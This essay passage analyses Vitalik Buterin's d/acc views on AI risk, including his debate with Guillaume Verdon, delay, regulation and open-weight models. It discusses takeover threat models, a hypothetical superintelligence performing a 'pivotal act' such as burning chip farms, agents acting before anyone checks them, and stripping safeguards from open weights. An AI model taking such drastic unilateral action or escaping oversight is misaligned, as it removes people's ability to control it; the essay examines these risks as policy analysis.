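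Buterin told 80,000 Hours that critics thought his list of defences was fine if superintelligence is 50 years away, but asked what happens if it is five. He replied that his own forecasts covered both cases, so it made sense to do some work for each. He also said the slow projects matter even in the five-year case, because people who want to delay AI need to know what they would use the extra time for. He thought society could push defensive technology 50 times harder than it does.

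These are good reasons to build the defences, but they don't show that the defences would hold, and Buterin doesn't really say that they would. The best argument for the defences is that they raise the capability an AI needs to take over. How much that helps depends on how AI grows. Suppose an AI would need a capability of 300 instead of 30, on the scale used earlier for rival AIs, and that the unit of time is a year. The better defences would then delay the point at which it could take over by about 2.3 years with exponential growth, or by 11 days with the faster kind of growth.

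d/acc is therefore much stronger against people who misuse AI, and against AIs not far above human level, than against the thing Shapira fears. That is still worth a lot. An engineered plague doesn't need a superintelligence behind it, and an AI that people catch at the first attempt may not get a second.

AI could also build the defences. Buterin described, as other people's theory, a superintelligence that carries out one "pivotal act" and then stops. The act might be to complete the whole d/acc list and burn every chip farm, which would give humanity a couple more decades. This would answer the objection that defences built by humans are too weak, but it requires trusting a superintelligence, and whoever directs it, with the fate of the world, and doing that safely would mean having already solved most of the problem.

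Wiblin raised a more practical worry on behalf of accelerationists, that people could use d/acc to block any project by saying its makers should be working on something more defensive. Buterin thought that was fair, and added that a safety campaigner could worry about the opposite, that accelerationists would call whatever they build defensive. He has seen this kind of relabeling at Ethereum, where he writes a blog post saying that something would be good to do, and people redescribe what they were doing anyway as part of his vision. Without some test of what counts as defensive, it will be hard to show that a project presented as d/acc doesn't qualify.

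### Merging with AI

Buterin sees a third bad outcome besides extinction and dictatorship, in which humans become pets of AIs. AIs would be so much cleverer than people that people would have no say in the future, and if any competition remained, whoever handed all their decisions to machines would win. He expects some superintelligence to run the world, so he would like it to be a human one.

Buterin thinks people could merge with AI gradually. They would start with better tools for working with AI by keyboard and mouse, then add eye tracking and some brain scanning, then move to brain-computer interfaces, and eventually upload their minds. The early steps already appeal to him. When he wants a specific picture from an image generator, he may go back and forth 20 times, erasing parts and asking for new ones. He wants the interfaces to be open-source because he doesn't want Microsoft, Google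 or Huawei uploading anyone's mind. A large brain-interface industry would also have a financial reason to argue that AI wholly separate from humans is the dangerous kind. Neurotechnology was a theme of the Bangkok d/acc day that Buterin opened, so merging is part of the d/acc programme as well as a personal interest of his.

Wiblin thought merging with AI was a false hope. Dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, he said, well before the interfaces were ready. He also argued that the human would slow the AI down, as a bird would slow down a plane built around it. Any company or country under pressure to use AI would therefore be under pressure to drop the human, unless somebody banned AI without humans in it.

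Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify. Success often depends on politics, deception and seeing through deception, which humans evolved to be good at. He also said that AI developers are already building a plane around a bird, because they train their models on terabytes of human-made text and video.

The point about training is clever but doesn't help him much. It shows that AI needed human text to get started, but once a model has learned from that text, it no longer needs the people who wrote it. Nor is it obvious that people will keep their edge in politics over AI trained on everything written about it. His example of 20 rounds of corrections is a better answer to Wiblin, because the person in it decides what the picture should be, which remains useful however fast the machine draws. The example leaves open whether people could keep control of an AI with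 its own goals, and whether they would need brain implants to do it.

Buterin conceded that competition might eventually squeeze people out. He cited *The Age of Em*, a book by Robin Hanson, who later joined him on the closing panel in Bangkok. In Hanson's future, uploaded minds copy themselves until there is no slack left for leisure, and Buterin feared that the minds able to pay for their own computing might become less and less conscious. He said that if he lived in that world, he might board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light. Though funny, this answer is close to an admission that merging doesn't solve the problem, since the pressure to drop the human part would continue inside the merged mind.

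The two also disagreed about whether being a pet would be so bad. Wiblin had enjoyed childhood, when other people ran everything and made it safe to play, and could imagine going back to something like it. Buterin thought many people would rather live harshly as lions than peacefully as sheep, and pointed to those who make ten million dollars and don't retire. Wiblin replied that such people get into the news more than those who are happy at home. Neither had polling on the question. Even if only a minority shared Buterin's preference, that would be enough to give merging a following, but it wouldn't make merging the right plan for everyone else.

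By May 2026 Buterin was also discussing more modest ideas. In The a16z Show's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), Sophia Dew and Binji Pande interviewed him about "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that give people safety and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. They also discussed the danger of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for yourself may matter more as AI gets better. People can act on these ideas now, without surgery, and they fit his complaint in February about AI agents that get too far before anyone checks their work. But they protect a person's judgement more than their power, since someone who thinks clearly and independently all their life could still have no say in what the superintelligences do.

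## How fast to go and who should control AI: delay, regulation and open models

### Verdon's case for speed

Buterin debated Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on 25 March 2026. The central question, as a16z crypto presented it, was whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the host recalls that Verdon had argued for acceleration anonymously until Forbes published his name.

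e/acc starts from thermodynamics, and the debate did too. On this view, life exists because matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into forms that capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. Living things are very good at this, and a human body gives off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun. A civilisation that keeps finding and using more energy continues the same process, and intelligence helps it to do so. Anyone who holds AI back is therefore working against a very old tendency, and will probably lose ground to people who go along with it.

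Even if the physics is right, it doesn't determine what people should want. It also doesn't distinguish between people and machines as users of energy. Machines that had killed everyone might use far more energy than people do, and by this measure that would be progress. Thermodynamics doesn't set a timetable either, since AGI in eight years would fit it as well as AGI in four. Buterin could accept all of the physics and still argue about how AI should be developed.

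Verdon's argument from competition is harder to answer. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, he thinks that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people pull ahead. The second point is a good objection to one country pausing alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds its rivals. As for the first, competition spreads power only if the competitors stay close together, and Buterin doubts they would. The number of competitors also matters. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips costing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same article, so a fierce contest between five companies could still leave everyone else with no power.

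### Four years or eight

Buterin isn't against AGI. According to Coinlive, he told Verdon that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He said he preferred eight years to four because extra computing power can't speed up the kinds of development that involve people and respect their circumstances. He pointed out that some people build advanced technology while others in the same city struggle with homelessness, and called this "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

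The general point is sound. A company can double its chips in a year, but a hospital that needs six years to change how it works will be ready if AGI arrives in eight years but not if it arrives in four. Homelessness is a less helpful example, because rich American cities have had decades to house people and haven't. Wealth can grow without reaching everyone, and four more years alone wouldn't change that.

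A rough calculation, which isn't Buterin's, shows why a four-year delay might be worth it when a 400-year delay wouldn't. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would immediately prevent all of those deaths, an assumption that strongly favors the accelerationists. A four-year delay would then mean about 250 million more deaths, or 3% of everyone alive. That would be worth it if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points, which is over a third of an 8% risk. If AGI would prevent only a quarter of deaths in its first few years, the delay would need to lower the risk by less than one point. Under the first assumption, a 400-year delay would mean about 25 billion more deaths, three times as many as extinction would cause today, so even removing the whole risk wouldn't justify it. People who also count the future generations that extinction would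 prevent could accept a much longer delay.

Whether a four-year delay would remove a third of the risk depends on how people used the time. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that people who want a delay should build defences and also work out how the transition to superintelligence should go. He didn't have a full answer himself. According to RT en Español, he said in July 2026 that humanity still had no fully satisfactory plan for the transition.

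He also told Verdon that he wasn't sure humanity was able to choose the eight-year path. The leading labs have since made it look slightly more plausible. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded to Dario Amodei's call in September to slow down by proposing that labs agree on limits to how clever superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each step up. Amodei has also set out what AI legislation should contain, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026). But a slowdown that the labs agree only among themselves would leave control with the few companies that already have it, because they would also decide when it is safe to go further.

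### Open hardware and a slowdown

Buterin and Verdon spent nearly 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, more than twice as long as on whether to slow down. Buterin's interest in open hardware fits his saying "not your silicon, not your keys". Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips that use random thermal noise to run AI on less energy, so he has a business interest in the subject as well as a philosophical one.

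More efficient chips would let people do more on their own machines, but they wouldn't necessarily spread power. A chip that is ten times as efficient would give both home users and data centres ten times as much computing from the same electricity. Publishing the design would let people check what the chip does, but they would still need a factory to make it. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* treats the concentration of chips as the best e/acc objection to Buterin's reliance on crypto, because better voting systems and marketplaces would still leave the chips with Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and a few cloud companies.

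That concentration also makes a slowdown easier to enforce. A government can inspect a handful of factories and large data centres, but not a billion laptops. If Buterin got the open hardware he wants, a later slowdown would need far more intrusive policing. For now he can partly avoid this conflict by calling for limits on only the largest sites, since nobody trains a leading model on a laptop. This fits Francis's report in November that he supports slowing the data-centre race. The approach would stop working if people found ways to train dangerous models on ordinary machines.

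### Regulating AI without trusting the regulator

In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, 80,000 Hours described its interview as partly about "how to regulate AI when you fear government". Wiblin suspected that disagreements over AI had more to do with trust in authority than with the technical arguments. He leaned towards accepting central control in exchange for safety, and attributed this to growing up in Australia, where the authorities made stupid mistakes but weren't malevolent. Buterin explained his own view by saying that he is "from Mother Russia".

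Buterin takes the case for central control seriously. If one body ran the most powerful AI, it could actually press a kill switch, and countries and companies wouldn't be racing each other, each hoping to win and take over the world. Wiblin added that countries might feel less pressure to put AI into their armed forces. Buterin agreed, and said that military AI was already leading in a bad direction.

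His objection is that nobody knows who would end up in charge. When they spoke, prediction markets gave Donald Trump about a 52% chance of being the next American president and Joe Biden about 35%, so even people who wanted the US government to control AI couldn't know who would be running it. He also pointed to countries that ban American technology. Their governments often want local products that they can use to spy on people, but the public supports the bans partly out of fear of US spying. An approach to AI safety that didn't require trusting the US would therefore have wide appeal abroad.

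Buterin thinks of government mainly as a source of incentives, and the liability rules he supported in 2025 fit that view. A court can make a company pay for harm after it happens, so no agency has to approve every model beforehand. This should work for ordinary accidents, but it works much less well for catastrophes, because a company with $10 billion can't lose more than that however much damage it does, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. For the risks that worry Buterin most, somebody would have to be able to stop a project in advance.

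Wiblin pressed Buterin on this, offering what he called a cynical explanation for the essay's popularity. Perhaps people loved it because Buterin had told both the optimists and the worriers that they were right, without choosing a side. Wiblin said the real issue was which of them should drive policy. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension and includes what companies and individuals choose to build. He said that many people in AI aren't simply maximising profit, and that they want to save the world but "especially want to be the one that does the saving". He thought he could do more good by giving them better things to build than by pushing for AI development to speed up or slow down.

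Buterin may well be right about where his influence lies, but this doesn't answer Wiblin's question. A government deciding whether a company may train a particular model can only allow it, forbid it or attach conditions. Buterin has since moved closer to taking a side by saying he is open to a pause and backing slower construction of data centres.

### Four alternatives to "work on AGI"

Buterin's February 2026 thread on X lists most clearly what he wants people to build instead. He was responding to Anatoly Yakovenko, a founder of the rival blockchain Solana, whose focus on AGI he found too narrow, according to Crypto News Navigator. The goal to "work on AGI" doesn't specify what kind of AGI to build or what it should do for anyone. Buterin wanted people to choose "a positive direction" over "undifferentiated acceleration", as Erdscribe quotes him. Shibu, in *Vitalik Buterin rekindles Ethereum–AI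 debate with subtle AGI nod*, counts four directions in the thread.

One proposal is private AI that people run themselves. Buterin had told Wiblin two years earlier that he had bought a laptop with a graphics chip just to run local models. A company can't log questions that never leave the user's machine, though a laptop can't hold the largest models. Another proposal is to use Ethereum as an economic layer for AI agents. An agent may have trouble opening a bank account, but it can hold a cryptographic key, pay another agent, or put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats.

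According to Decrypt, he also wants AI to help people check software, including formal verification proofs, and use apps without relying on a centralised interface. A person's own AI could read a financial app's code and warn them before they signed anything, so they wouldn't have to trust the company's website. This is a good use of AI because the work is tedious for humans, and a proof checker can catch the AI's mistakes.

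The remaining direction is better prediction markets, voting and governance. Buterin thinks some older ideas have become practical because of AI and zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. One is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on a question uses n² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four, so people can show how strongly they feel without dominating the result. But if that person creates 100 fake accounts with one credit each, they can cast 100 votes on one question. AI makes convincing fake people easier to create, so the system needs a way to prove that each account belongs to a different human, preferably without revealing which one.

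These are useful projects, but none of them would stop somebody else from building AGI. Decrypt contrasts the thread with Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and that agents could soon "join the workforce". Ten days later, Buterin complained about agents that get too far before anyone checks their work. The economic layer could make that problem worse, because an agent with its own money can get further.

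### Models nobody can recall

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the part of Buterin's position hardest to reconcile with caution. They spread power because a government can't cut off a country that already has the file, and a company can't raise the price. But if a model proves dangerous, nobody can take it back, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Buterin had described a related problem before the thread. According to Crypto News Navigator, he said that open source is the only way to make something truly secure in crypto, but that opening an AI model or its training data makes it much more vulnerable to attack. A good cipher stays safe when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. An AI model has no such key, and someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output and search privately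 for one that fools the model.

Mowshowitz raised a broader objection on 3 December, after AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography. He expects AI to gain more abilities that nobody planned for, and thinks some could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead. A lead gives those companies time to warn people and fix problems before everyone has the same ability.

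Buterin had answered this line of argument five days earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he is sympathetic to open-weight labs because concentrated control would leave countries and institutions dependent on a few firms. He also thinks public weights would give more people access to defensive tools. His follow-up to his first essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025, Chinese translation), compares the defence he wants to democratic Switzerland and contrasts it with the lords and castles of medieval feudalism. A closed lab that protects everyone by staying ahead is much closer to the feudal model.

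A lead helps more when repairs are quick. Suppose closed models are six months ahead of open ones. If a lab finds a flaw in a popular program and developers fix it within a month, users have five months to install the fix. If the lab had published the model straight away, attackers could have started looking for the flaw on the same day as the defenders. But replacing the cryptography in most of the world's devices takes years, so a six-month lead would run out long before the work was done. Mowshowitz has the better argument about quick repairs. For slow ones, Buterin's advice to strengthen defences before anyone finds the attack matters more than who is ahead.

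Open weights also weaken Buterin's proposal that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs. If a warning sign appears after the weights are public, people can stop training new models, but the model that caused the warning will still be running. He could support releasing only models that are safely below the danger level, but then somebody would have to decide where that level is.

Buterin has suggested one alternative, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions. If the model needed all five of its parts to run, any one of the five countries holding them could stop it. If it needed only three, no single country could block it, but three could use it against the other two. The sandbox would also be slow, since five hops between countries at 50 milliseconds each would add a quarter of a second to every word, and it can't protect a model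 that is already public. It seems to be part of Buterin's description of what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights.

### Safety-minded labs racing for a lead

Buterin makes this suggestion in *Contra Scott on SURA*, which mainly attacks what Scott Alexander calls Plan C. Under this plan, the AI companies that care about safety go as fast as they can, pause together just before superintelligence becomes dangerous, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this is almost the same as openly trying to dominate the world, since people in both cases accelerate because they believe they are the good guys. He applies a rule he learned from Alexander's older writing, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. If several labs followed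 Plan C, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they would end up racing. He also doubts that people in other countries could enforce promises to share the gains. He is more sympathetic to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), in which employees who think their company is building something that could end the world resign and publicly explain why, though EconoTimes reports that he also suggested quieter ways to leave. A serious reply from Alexander's side is that careless people may take the lead when careful ones leave. Buterin's point about racing is strong when several labs think of themselves as the careful one. If only one lab were careful, he would have to rely on his other objections, that it might fail to make its AI safe and that nobody outside could hold it to its promises.
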